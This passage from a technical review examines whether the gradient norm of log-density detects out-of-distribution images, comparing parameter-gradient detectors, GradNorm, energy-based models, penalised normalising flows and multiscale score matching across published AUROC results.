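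Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but the likelihood test flags only the few dark grey pixels, whose density is 0.0001. The white pixels occupy a much smaller region of colour space than the black ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The gradient norm could not pick out the white or the dark grey pixels, because the density is constant within each of the three regions.

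Better coordinates seem to help. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that likelihood performs about as well as leading detectors when the model learns the density of features from a good image encoder. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), suggested looking for representations with lower entropy. Bomatter and colleagues also change coordinates by testing a flow's noise vectors instead of the images. The gradient norm would add little for these vectors, because under a standard Gaussian it ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does.

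Another option is to divide p(x) by a background density q(x) that describes where anomalies are likely to fall. A change of coordinates changes both densities by the same factor |det J|, so their ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh favour such ratios because they make the assumption about anomalies explicit, though the user still has to choose q. The norm of the gradient of log(p/q) still depends on the units, because the factor J⁻ᵀ remains after the volume terms cancel.

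### The parameter gradient

Dauncey and colleagues avoid the dependence on input coordinates by differentiating with respect to the weights θ. Their proof takes one line. In

log p_θ(t) = log p_θ(x) − log |det J|,

the last term depends on the input and the change of coordinates but not on θ. Its derivative with respect to θ is zero, so ∇_θ log p_θ(t) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x).

The size of the gradient with respect to a trained model's weights may be a useful signal because it should be larger for an unfamiliar input. At the optimum, the gradients from the training examples average to zero, and Dauncey and colleagues expect each one to be small. They compare an OOD input to an outlier in linear regression, which can shift the fitted line more than an ordinary data point does.

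A Gaussian with learned mean μ and standard deviation σ shows how this differs from the input gradient. Its parameter gradient has two parts:

∇_μ log p = (x − μ)/σ² and ∂ log p/∂σ = (‖x − μ‖²/σ² − d)/σ.

The gradient with respect to μ has the same length as the input gradient, so it vanishes at the mean. The gradient with respect to σ vanishes on the typical shell, but with d = 3,072 and σ = 1 it is −3,072 at the mean, while its standard deviation across samples is about 78. The norm of the whole parameter gradient therefore flags the mean as out-of-distribution.

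The proof applies only to a fixed set of weights. If the data are in units ten times smaller and μ is converted to match, the gradient entries for μ also become ten times smaller. Dauncey and colleagues caution that assumptions about distance often remain in the parameters. Training a new network on hue, saturation and value would also produce a different model with different gradients. Energy-based models are harder to handle because their normalising constant Z depends on the weights, so it doesn't drop out of the parameter gradient as it does from the input gradient.

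Statisticians have a standard way to remove the dependence on how the parameters are scaled, the Fisher information metric:

‖∇_θ log p‖²_F = (∇_θ log p)ᵀ F⁻¹ (∇_θ log p), where F = E[(∇_θ log p)(∇_θ log p)ᵀ].

The expectation is over samples from the model. Multiplying by F⁻¹ gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are usually small. But Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model has about 44 million parameters, so storing F would take roughly 7,700 terabytes. They estimated small pieces of F from 1,024 generated images and found that the diagonal entries averaged about five times the size of the others. They therefore approximated F within each layer by a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to one squared Euclidean norm per layer.

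They keep these norms separate because their typical sizes differ by orders of magnitude, and a few layers would dominate the total. Their detector works as follows:

1. Backpropagate the log-likelihood of the input and record the squared norm of the gradient for each layer.
2. Take logarithms, and fit a normal distribution to each layer's values on held-out in-distribution data.
3. For a new input, add up the negative log-densities of its values under these normal distributions.

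A layer counts against the input if its gradient is unusually small or unusually large. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant has no effect, because it shifts the new value and the fitted mean equally. Adding up the layers treats them as independent, which is only roughly right because the gradient norms of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA faces, GTSRB traffic signs and ImageNet32, a collection of varied photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They tested each model against the other four datasets, which gives 20 pairs. For diffusion models they again used the one-step likelihood. The average AUROCs were:

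| Model | Images per test | Typicality | Layer-wise parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.726 | 0.852 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.813 | 0.879 |

Results for individual pairs of datasets differ widely from the averages. With Glow trained on traffic signs, the AUROC for single house-number images rose from 0.347 to 0.986. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it barely changed for house numbers, from 0.860 to 0.875, and for faces it rose from 0.368 to only 0.516, which is about chance. With the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, parameter gradients did much worse than typicality on house numbers, at 0.557 against 0.901.

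Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits more than the diffusion model because it has more layers (1,353 compared with 276) and therefore more norms. Both tests performed poorly with a variational autoencoder that generated unconvincing images. The main benchmark does not include the input gradient, so it cannot show which of the two gradients detects unfamiliar images better.

### Stopping training early

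Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found that a fully trained model is often not the best detector. It should be the best if the parameter gradient works because training has brought the weights to an optimum. They applied the same layer-wise method to Glow models at several points during 250 epochs (passes through the training data). A model trained on house numbers detected single face images with an AUROC of 0.985 after ten epochs and 0.938 after 250. For ImageNet32 images, the figures were 0.983 and 0.909.

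Longer training sometimes helped. The model trained on ImageNet32 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.895 after 40 epochs and 0.999 at the end. For a CIFAR-10 model tested on ImageNet32, the AUROC rose from 0.589 after 100 epochs to 0.700. The best stopping point varied widely between datasets, so a user without OOD examples would need some other way to choose it.

Montazeran and Köthe think the detector responds mainly to colours, textures and simple structures, which the model learns early. On a simple dataset such as SVHN, further training makes the detection scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. On ImageNet32 the gap between the scores keeps widening, but the AUROC was already close to 1 for most of the other datasets.

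With Glow fully trained on ImageNet32, Montazeran and Köthe report an AUROC of 0.9998 for single face images and 0.9996 for CIFAR-10, whereas Dauncey and colleagues obtained 0.300 and 0.438 with essentially the same method. Dauncey and colleagues also argued that no meaningful boundary separates the subjects of CIFAR-10 from those of ImageNet32, and warned that the algorithm used to resize images can greatly affect performance. The near-perfect separation of those two datasets may therefore reflect image processing rather than recognition of unfamiliar subjects.

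### GradNorm, a different method with a similar name

GradNorm needs no density model. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, take an ordinary classifier with C classes and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution u and its predicted probabilities. They differentiate this with respect to the weights W of the last layer and add up the absolute values of the entries:

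s(x) = ‖∂KL(u‖softmax f(x))/∂W‖₁,

where f(x) is the vector of outputs that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

A large value marks the input as in-distribution, which is the opposite of what most users of input gradients expect. The classifier tends to be confident about familiar images, so its prediction is far from uniform and the gradient is large. The direction depends on the target, because familiar images had the smaller gradients when Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with the predicted class.

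*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes GradNorm as the norm of the input gradient of the loss at the predicted label, which tends to be larger for OOD inputs. This differs from Huang and colleagues' GradNorm in the variable the gradient is taken with respect to, the target used in the loss, and whether OOD inputs are expected to score higher or lower.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using four sets of unfamiliar images. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the best alternative, the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated outputs). With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm accepted 55% of unfamiliar ones and the energy score accepted 71%. Using the gradients of all layers instead of only the last lowered GradNorm's AUROC to 0.811.

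They also showed that the last-layer gradient has a simple form. If h is the vector of features entering that layer and p_k is the predicted probability of class k, then

s(x) = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|.

GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by the prediction's distance from uniform. The classifier computes both factors when it makes its prediction, so GradNorm requires no backpropagation.

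In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) asked whether gradients contribute anything beyond this product. On six dataset pairs drawn from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the distance from uniform alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, against 0.906 for GradNorm. On ImageNet it scored 0.816, below GradNorm's 0.864, so the size of the features did matter there. But multiplying that size by the energy score gave 0.879 without using any gradient. They concluded that GradNorm succeeds because it combines information about features and predictions.

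They also tested the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce large gradients because the network would have to learn new features. They designed a gradient-based detection score that included training examples from every class, so that a good fit required a real mapping from images to labels. If the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should work better than those from the last layer. Instead, the last layer did better, with an average AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.787 for the whole network.

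This criticism applies less directly to density models. In any fully connected layer, the weight gradient for one input is the product of the features entering the layer and an error signal from the layers above, so its Euclidean norm is the product of their norms. For GradNorm, the error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and 1/C. In the inner layers of a flow or diffusion model, it depends on all later computation, and computing it generally requires backpropagation. Igoe and colleagues tested only classifiers, so we don't know whether a gradient-free measure could replace the layer-wise norms in density models.

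## Experiments with energy-based models and normalising flows

In *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2016), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues used the norm of the input gradient to find anomalies, three years before Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it under the name approximate mass. The energy itself did slightly better than the norm on eight of the paper's nine datasets. In later experiments with other models, the norm's results range from near-perfect detection to near-perfect reversal, sometimes on the same pair of datasets.

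### The gradient as a reconstruction error

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to recover a clean input from a noisy copy. Zhai and colleagues used a known link between such networks and score matching, which lets them train an energy-based model as a denoising autoencoder with the output

f(x) = x − ∇ₓE(x).

The difference between an input and its reconstruction is then the energy gradient, so

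‖x − f(x)‖² = ‖∇ₓE(x)‖² = ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖².

Anomaly detectors already flagged inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. In this model, the same rule flags inputs with a large gradient norm.

Zhai and colleagues expected normal inputs to lie near local minima of the energy, where the gradient is close to zero. They recognised that an outlier near a local maximum would also have a small gradient, but argued that this becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. Their argument leaves out saddle points, where the gradient is also zero but the energy curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In two or more dimensions, the midpoint between two well-separated Gaussian peaks is a saddle point.

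In the fully connected version of the model, the energy is ½‖x − b‖² minus a network output that grows at most linearly, where b is a learned vector. The quadratic term dominates far from the data, which gives the model the light tails that the test requires.

The nine datasets include network traffic, medical records, gestures and photographs. Zhai and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class of interest) and recall (the share of that class that the detector flags). The gap between the energy and the gradient norm was largest on recordings of aircraft-handling gestures, where the energy scored 0.902 and the norm 0.879. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal, the energy scored 0.878 and the norm 0.868. The norm scored higher only on the Thyroid medical data, by 0.001. Zhai and colleagues also show seven photographs that look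 like the normal class but don't belong to it. All seven had small gradients but energies high enough to flag them.

The energy's small advantage did not appear in a later comparison. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) reimplemented both tests in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* and ran them 20 times on each of five tabular datasets. The gradient norm had the higher average AUROC on all five, by 0.003 to 0.020.

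F1 scores differ far more between papers than between the two tests. For the gradient norm on Thyroid, Zhai and colleagues report 0.839, a 2018 paper by Zong and colleagues reports 0.151, and Alvarez and colleagues report 0.236. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that some experiments did not include all the anomalies. The data also differ. Zhai and colleagues list 7,200 records with 10% outliers, while Alvarez and colleagues list 3,772 with 2.5%.

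The F1 score for CIFAR-10 may also overstate how well the method detects outliers. *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging with Deep Perceptual Autoencoders* (2020) gives Zhai and colleagues' method an average AUROC of only 0.588 when one CIFAR-10 class is normal. The two results need not conflict, because a detector that accepts every image already has an F1 score of 0.82 if 30% of the test images are outliers and normal images count as the class of interest.

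Comparisons with newer models have the same problem. *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) uses the energy of a model trained alongside a generator, and reports an F1 score 0.199 higher than that of Zhai and colleagues' method on network-intrusion data. But when Alvarez and colleagues re-ran Zhai and colleagues' energy test on this kind of data, its F1 score rose from 0.740 to 0.966, so the implementation and test protocol matter at least as much as the choice of model.

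### Reading a density out of a classifier

Grathwohl and colleagues tested approximate mass on a joint energy-based model (JEM), an ordinary image classifier whose outputs also define a density. For each class y, the classifier outputs a number f(x)[y], called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. JEM uses the same exponentials to define a joint density of images and labels:

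p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z.

Adding this up over the classes gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z, so E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]).

Adding the same number to every logit changes the density but not the class probabilities. For example, two images with logits (2, 1) and (7, 6) get the same class probabilities, but the second has e⁵, or about 148, times the density. Ordinary classifier training ignores this common shift, and JEM uses it to fit the density. The input gradient is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities:

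∇ₓ log p(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇ₓf(x)[y].

JEM's training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The derivative of the second with respect to the weights θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = E_{x′∼p}[∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ,

so training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. To draw them, Grathwohl and colleagues start from random noise and repeatedly apply

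x ← x + ∇ₓ log p(x) + 0.01ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. They take 20 such steps for each update of the weights. To save time, they store 10,000 earlier samples and continue from one of these 95% of the time.

A correct sampler with this step size would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This procedure uses only 0.01, so it mostly climbs towards higher density. Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*, point out that this climb should end where the gradient is small. If training makes the generated images resemble the real ones, real images should have small gradients too. They found that the energy gradients of training images were smaller in JEM than in an ordinary classifier. This gives a reason for approximate mass to work in JEM that doesn't depend on the typical set.

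### JEM's results

Grathwohl and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and four other image sets as OOD data. One consists of blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs, and another is CIFAR-100, which has the same format but shows 100 other kinds of object. They compared JEM with two Glow models and with IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model by Du and Mordatch. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Detection score | SVHN | Blended CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
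|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Likelihood | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | Approximate mass | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IGEBM | Likelihood | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| IGEBM | Approximate mass | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Glow | Likelihood | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Glow | Approximate mass | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Class-conditional Glow | Likelihood | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
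| Class-conditional Glow | Approximate mass | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

With JEM, approximate mass beat the likelihood on all four sets and raised the average from 0.685 to 0.805. With the first Glow model, it corrected the reversal on house numbers but did worse than chance on every other set. The class-conditional Glow, which also uses labels, gave almost every blended image a smaller gradient than almost every real photograph. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that neither test is reliable for flows. They downloaded the first Glow model pretrained but trained the class-conditional one themselves with the same code, so the two may differ in more than their use of labels.

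Another test used a blank image with every value set to zero. Approximate mass had an AUROC of 0.75 with JEM and 0.0 with IGEBM. In IGEBM, the blank image therefore had a smaller gradient than nearly every photograph, just as the mean of a Gaussian has a smaller gradient than its samples. The Glow models gave no usable number because the calculation was numerically unstable.

### How much depends on labels

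JEM is trained on CIFAR-10 images with their class labels, so its results are not evidence for a fully unsupervised test. Its detector is built without OOD examples and needs no label to score a new image.

A user with labels can more simply flag images for which a classifier's highest class probability is low. In Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments, this method, applied to an ordinary classifier of the same type, had AUROCs of 0.93, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.62 on the four sets, in the order of the table. These are higher than the AUROCs for JEM's approximate mass on SVHN and CIFAR-100, nearly equal on the blends, and clearly lower only on faces.

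IGEBM is the closest to an unsupervised test, because Grathwohl and colleagues used a version trained without labels. Approximate mass raised its AUROC on house numbers from 0.63 to 0.84. On the other three datasets, approximate mass changed the AUROC by at most 0.05, and lowered it on two of them. With this score, IGEBM reached only 0.55 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.82 for JEM. Training with labels may explain much of that gap, but the two models also differ in other ways.

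Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, directly studied the effect of labels on OOD detection using density, but not its gradient. They trained energy-based models without labels by three methods, one of which used sampling as in JEM. Compared with flows, the average area under the precision–recall curve for detecting OOD data was 11.9% higher with one method, 4.3% higher with another and 4.3% lower with the third.

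Elflein and colleagues then added a classification loss, as JEM does. For models trained on images of clothing, this improved the detection of other real images by 34% to 51%. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the effect ranged from an 11% drop to a 7% gain, and the drop occurred with the method closest to JEM's. Fitting the density to the internal features of a trained classifier helped much more, improving detection on CIFAR-10 by about 50% for all three methods. Their network was much smaller than JEM's, so the classification loss may have a different effect in JEM's network.

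### Repeat runs and later energy-based models

Piland and colleagues trained five JEMs with Grathwohl and colleagues' code. On house numbers, approximate mass had an AUROC of 0.70 ± 0.07 and the likelihood had 0.67 ± 0.03, a difference within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, approximate mass had 0.74 ± 0.04 and the likelihood had 0.67 ± 0.01, which was also a smaller gain than in the original. The gain matched the published one only on the blended images, where the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.65. About half of the attempted runs failed because the sampler's output grew without limit.

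Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained two JEMs that differed only in their random seed. At first, both models' energies ranked house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs in the wrong order. After epoch 65, one run's AUROC varied between 0.42 and 0.57, while the other's eventually rose to 0.61. Neither reached the published 0.67, and both runs collapsed before epoch 125. Knopov did not measure the gradient norm, but it is the slope of this same unstable energy.

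Another energy-based test runs the sampler on the new image, then measures the energy of the result. Knopov tried this with 20 sampler steps on five OOD datasets at two points in training. In all ten cases it did worse than measuring the energy of the original image. For house numbers at the better of the two points, the AUROC fell from 0.568 to 0.500.

*Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) changed the energy function to make training more stable. Each class has a fixed centre in the network's feature space, and the energy is defined by the squared distance between the image's features and that centre. On the same four OOD sets, approximate mass scored 0.88, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87, all higher than with JEM. But the likelihood improved more, to 0.84, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.86, so approximate mass led by at most 0.04. This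 model also trains on labels. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have tested JEM-style models almost exclusively on images.

### A reversal during training

In *Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chali, Kucher and colleagues (2023) tracked the gradient norm while training RealNVP, a flow made of coupling layers that each change part of the input by an amount computed from the rest. They took the design from *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and trained a model with about 60 million weights on CIFAR-10. They call the norm itself "approximate mass", without the minus sign, so a higher value in their paper indicates a more unusual input.

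At epoch 60, house numbers tended to have larger gradients than CIFAR-10 photographs, as the test requires. By epoch 100, the order had reversed. The model evaluated after full training had an AUROC of 0.0008, so when a house number was paired with a photograph, the house number had the larger gradient in only about 8 of every 10,000 pairs.

Chali and colleagues blame overfitting. They write the norm as ‖∇ₓp‖/p, as Mahmood and colleagues did. Training raises the density p at the training images, which on its own would shrink the norm. They suggest that ‖∇ₓp‖ grows even faster, because the difference in density between training images and neighbouring points increases. This problem might not be visible in the likelihood.

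Comparing the gradients of training images with those of held-out CIFAR-10 images would help test this explanation, but Chali and colleagues report no such comparison. The reversal could also come from a better fit, without overfitting. A Gaussian fitted to photographs gives smooth images small gradients, and a flow could come to do the same with house numbers as it learns the photographs' fine detail. How steep the density can become also depends on the noise added to the pixels in training.

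### Training with a gradient penalty

To prevent the reversal, Chali and colleagues add the gradient norm to the training loss:

min_θ −log p_θ(x) + α‖∇ₓ log p_θ(x)‖, with α = 2.

The penalty requires a second backpropagation for every batch. It raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.0008 to 0.969. For a smaller model trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), the AUROC rose from 0.977 to 0.994.

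The AUROC of 0.977 contradicts the paper's text. Chali and colleagues write that without the penalty, familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones for both pairs. If that were true for clothing, the AUROC should be below 0.5, as it is for CIFAR-10. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so their experiments clearly show the reversal for only one pair of datasets.

A Gaussian shows one effect of such a penalty. Suppose that the data have variance λ along one axis, and choose the model's variance v to minimise the average negative log-density plus α times the average squared gradient. The squared version is easier to solve than the one Chali and colleagues used. Apart from a constant, the loss is

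½ log v + λ/(2v) + αλ/v²,

and it is smallest when v² − λv − 4αλ = 0. With α = 2, data variances of 1 and 0.01 lead to model variances of about 3.37 and 0.29. The penalty therefore widens the narrow axis by a factor of 29 and the wide axis by only 3.4.

The narrow axis now contributes 58% of the average squared norm, down from 99%. A point ten standard deviations out along the wide axis, which the unpenalised norm failed to detect, now has a norm 6.5 times the root-mean-square value. But this effect can't fully explain the result for house numbers. Smooth images lie near the centre along the narrow axes, so a penalised Gaussian would still give them small gradients in those directions.

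Piland and colleagues show that a gradient penalty can work without a learned density. They train a classifier with an equal mix of the usual classification loss and the norm of the energy gradient, and leave out JEM's sampling. Their printed formula has a minus sign that would reward large gradients, but they describe the term as favouring small ones. Approximate mass had AUROCs of 0.71 on house numbers, 0.81 on blended images and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, practically the same as in their JEM runs. Training took 15 hours per model instead of 85.

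Nothing in this loss makes the gradient large for unfamiliar images. The classification loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could shift all of an image's logits by the same amount to make the energy constant everywhere. Its predictions would not change and the penalty would fall to zero, but the norm could no longer distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The method works because training flattens the energy more around familiar images than elsewhere. The norm therefore reflects where training has reduced the gradient, and it need not describe the distribution of the data. A flow cannot flatten its density everywhere, because the density must integrate to one and the likelihood term rewards concentrating it on the data.

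Chali and colleagues tested the penalised flows on seven more OOD sets and report an average AUROC of 0.976 over all the tests, compared with 0.840 for the best of three rival methods. The results for colour images are surprisingly uniform, with AUROCs of 0.968 for both Places365 (scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals), 0.970 for traffic signs and 0.978 for textures. Scenes and animals overlap considerably with the content of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the detector may be responding to how the images were resized, which Dauncey and colleagues warned can strongly affect such tests. Chali and colleagues also chose α = 2 because it gave the best results, and a user without OOD examples could not choose α this way.

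### One class as normal

The penalised flow did less well when Chali and colleagues trained it on a single class and treated the other classes of the same dataset as anomalies. This test keeps the image format and processing the same, so the detector has to respond to the content. On handwritten digits, the flow's average AUROC was 0.752, compared with about 0.97 for each of two methods designed for this task. On CIFAR-10, the flow scored 0.761, ahead of their 0.664 and 0.657.

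The AUROC varied widely between digits. It was 0.977 when the normal class was the digit 6, but 0.064 when it was the digit 1. Without the 1, the average would be 0.83. The other digits nearly always had smaller gradients than unseen 1s, even though training had penalised large gradients on 1s, so the penalty does not guarantee the right order. Chali and colleagues suggest that the input gradient responds more to low-level features than to meaning. This could explain weak results, but not an almost complete reversal for one digit.

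### Why Glow and RealNVP disagree

On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, approximate mass has an AUROC of 0.95 with one Glow model, 0.47 with another and 0.0008 with RealNVP. The architectures differ, but a difference in training alone could explain these results, since approximate mass put the two datasets in the same order with RealNVP at epoch 60 as with the first Glow model. Grathwohl and colleagues report only one result for each Glow model, so their figures don't show whether the order also changed as Glow trained.

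*FlowGuard* (2026), which uses a flow to detect attacks on an intrusion-detection system, warns that users must determine for each dataset and model whether high or low likelihood indicates an attack. The gradient norm needs the same precaution. With RealNVP, a two-sided test that also flags unusually small norms would catch most house numbers even without a penalty. It would not help where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution norms overlap, as they do with the class-conditional Glow.

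SVHN's house numbers are much simpler than CIFAR-10's photographs, and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) argues that image complexity can control a flow's likelihood. Any quantity that tracks smoothness will separate the two sets well, with an AUROC near one or near zero depending on its sign. A clear reversal on this pair is enough to refute the idea that familiar images always have small gradients. But a high AUROC does not show that a detector recognises unfamiliar subjects, and this also applies to the multiscale detectors that researchers have tested on this pair.

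CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs have the same format as CIFAR-10's and differ mainly in what they show. Glow and IGEBM, the two models trained without labels, did little better or worse than guessing on it, with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.55. Chali and colleagues did not test their penalised flow on CIFAR-100.

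## Experiments with networks that learn the gradient itself

With an energy-based model or a flow, the detector has to differentiate a learned density. A score network learns the input gradient directly, though only for data with noise added. A diffusion model contains such a network, so a detector can get the gradient from one forward pass.

### Denoising score matching

Hyvärinen's score matching objective contains second derivatives of the log-density, which are expensive to compute for a large network. Denoising score matching avoids them by adding noise. Mahmood and colleagues credit the idea to Pascal Vincent, who connected denoising autoencoders to score matching in 2011. Each training step works as follows:

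1. Take a training image x, draw standard Gaussian noise ε, and form the noisy image x̃ = x + σε, where σ is the noise level.
2. Compute the target (x − x̃)/σ², a vector that points from the noisy image back towards the clean one.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared distance between its output and the target.

The network cannot match the target exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average target, (E[x | x̃] − x̃)/σ². This average is the input gradient of the noised density

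p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx.

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing the resulting integral by p_σ(x̃) gives the average of (x − x̃)/σ² over all the clean images that could have produced x̃. If denoised(x̃) stands for the average clean image E[x | x̃], then

denoised(x̃) − x̃ = σ²∇log p_σ(x̃).

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. For example, suppose the data take only the values 0 and 10, equally often, and σ = 2. A noisy value of 4 came from 0 with probability 0.924 and from 10 with probability 0.076, so the denoised value is 0.76. The gradient is (0.76 − 4)/4 = −0.81, which points towards the more likely source.

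With a finite training set, the training objective is minimised by the gradient of the log-density of the training images smoothed with Gaussian noise. At a low noise level, a network that reached this minimum would give every new photograph a large gradient pointing towards the nearest training image. The method therefore relies on the network not memorising its training set.

### How the gradient norm differs from reconstruction error

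Many detectors that use diffusion models add noise to an image, denoise it and measure the distance from the original. This reconstruction error is related to the gradient norm but is a different quantity. The network's estimate of the added noise is ε̂ = −σ∇log p_σ(x̃), so

‖∇log p_σ(x̃)‖ = ‖ε̂‖/σ and ‖denoised(x̃) − x‖ = σ‖ε̂ − ε‖.

Unlike the reconstruction error, the gradient norm depends only on the length of the estimated noise, not on whether the estimate is correct. If a network returned −ε instead of ε, the gradient norm would be unchanged, but the reconstruction error would be 2σ‖ε‖.

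Averaging over the noise for a fixed image x, and integrating by parts, gives a more exact link:

E‖denoised(x̃) − x‖² = σ²d + σ⁴E‖∇log p_σ(x̃)‖² − 2σ⁴E[κ_σ(x̃)],

where d is the number of values in the image and κ_σ is the curvature of log p_σ. The average reconstruction error therefore rises with the squared gradient norm and falls with the curvature. In a Gaussian the curvature is the same everywhere, so both quantities rank images in the same order once averaged over the noise. In other densities the order can differ.

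If the detector gives the network the original image without adding noise, the gradient norm is the reconstruction error divided by σ². The distinction between the two then disappears, as it did with Zhai and colleagues' autoencoder.

### Ten gradient norms for each image

Mahmood and colleagues' method, Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA), combines gradient norms from several noise levels, because no single level revealed every outlier in their toy density. For images, the method has four steps:

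1. Train one score network on the in-distribution images at ten noise levels, which fall in equal ratios from 1 to 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The network receives the noise level as an extra input.
2. Pass every training image through the network at each of the ten settings and record the gradient norms, multiplied by σ.
3. Fit a second-stage model to these lists of ten numbers. Mahmood and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians, a small normalising flow, and a store of the training lists for nearest-neighbour search.
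4. Compute the ten norms of a new image, and flag it if the second-stage model gives them a low density or finds them far from their five nearest neighbours.

Multiplying by σ keeps the norms comparable across noise levels. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the training targets are about 5,500 long at the lowest noise level and 55 at the highest. In Mahmood and colleagues' formulas, the network receives the original image without added noise, so each norm measures how far the denoiser would move that image. At the higher noise levels, a clean image is unlike anything the network saw in training, but the second stage compares it with other clean images.

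MSMA's second stage learns which gradient norms are normal at each noise level and how they vary together, so it can flag an image whose gradient is unusually small. Approximate mass cannot, because it assumes that familiar images have small gradients. MSMA therefore solves the problem of reversed rankings, but it cannot distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images when their norms are the same.

Mahmood and colleagues found such an overlap when they used only the lowest noise level. A network trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) gave handwritten digits (MNIST) roughly the same norms as clothing, although it gave CIFAR-10 photographs much larger ones. In a two-dimensional plot of all ten norms, the digits and the clothing separated better, but the AUROCs for this pair were still modest:

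| In-distribution | OOD data | Gaussian mixture | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 | Age 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 | Age 2 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 | Age 4 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
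| Brain scans, ages 9–11 | Age 6 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

In separating CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers, all three versions beat the 0.83 that approximate mass achieved with JEM, and they used no labels. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the photographs, the nearest-neighbour version accepted 4.1% of the house numbers and the Gaussian mixture version 11.4%. The nearest-neighbour version was the best for this pair but the worst for separating clothing from digits, where a likelihood-ratio method tuned for that pair had reached 0.994.

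Mahmood and colleagues also tested how many noise levels the method needs. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 1, 3, 10, 15 or 20 levels and tested on a mixture of other photographs. Ten levels worked best, 15 and 20 gave similar results, and three were too few. The one-level version used only the highest level, so this test did not cover a low or medium level on its own. Changing the highest noise level from 1 to 0.5, 2 or 10 did not help. They took their default settings from earlier work on image generation and used them in every main experiment.

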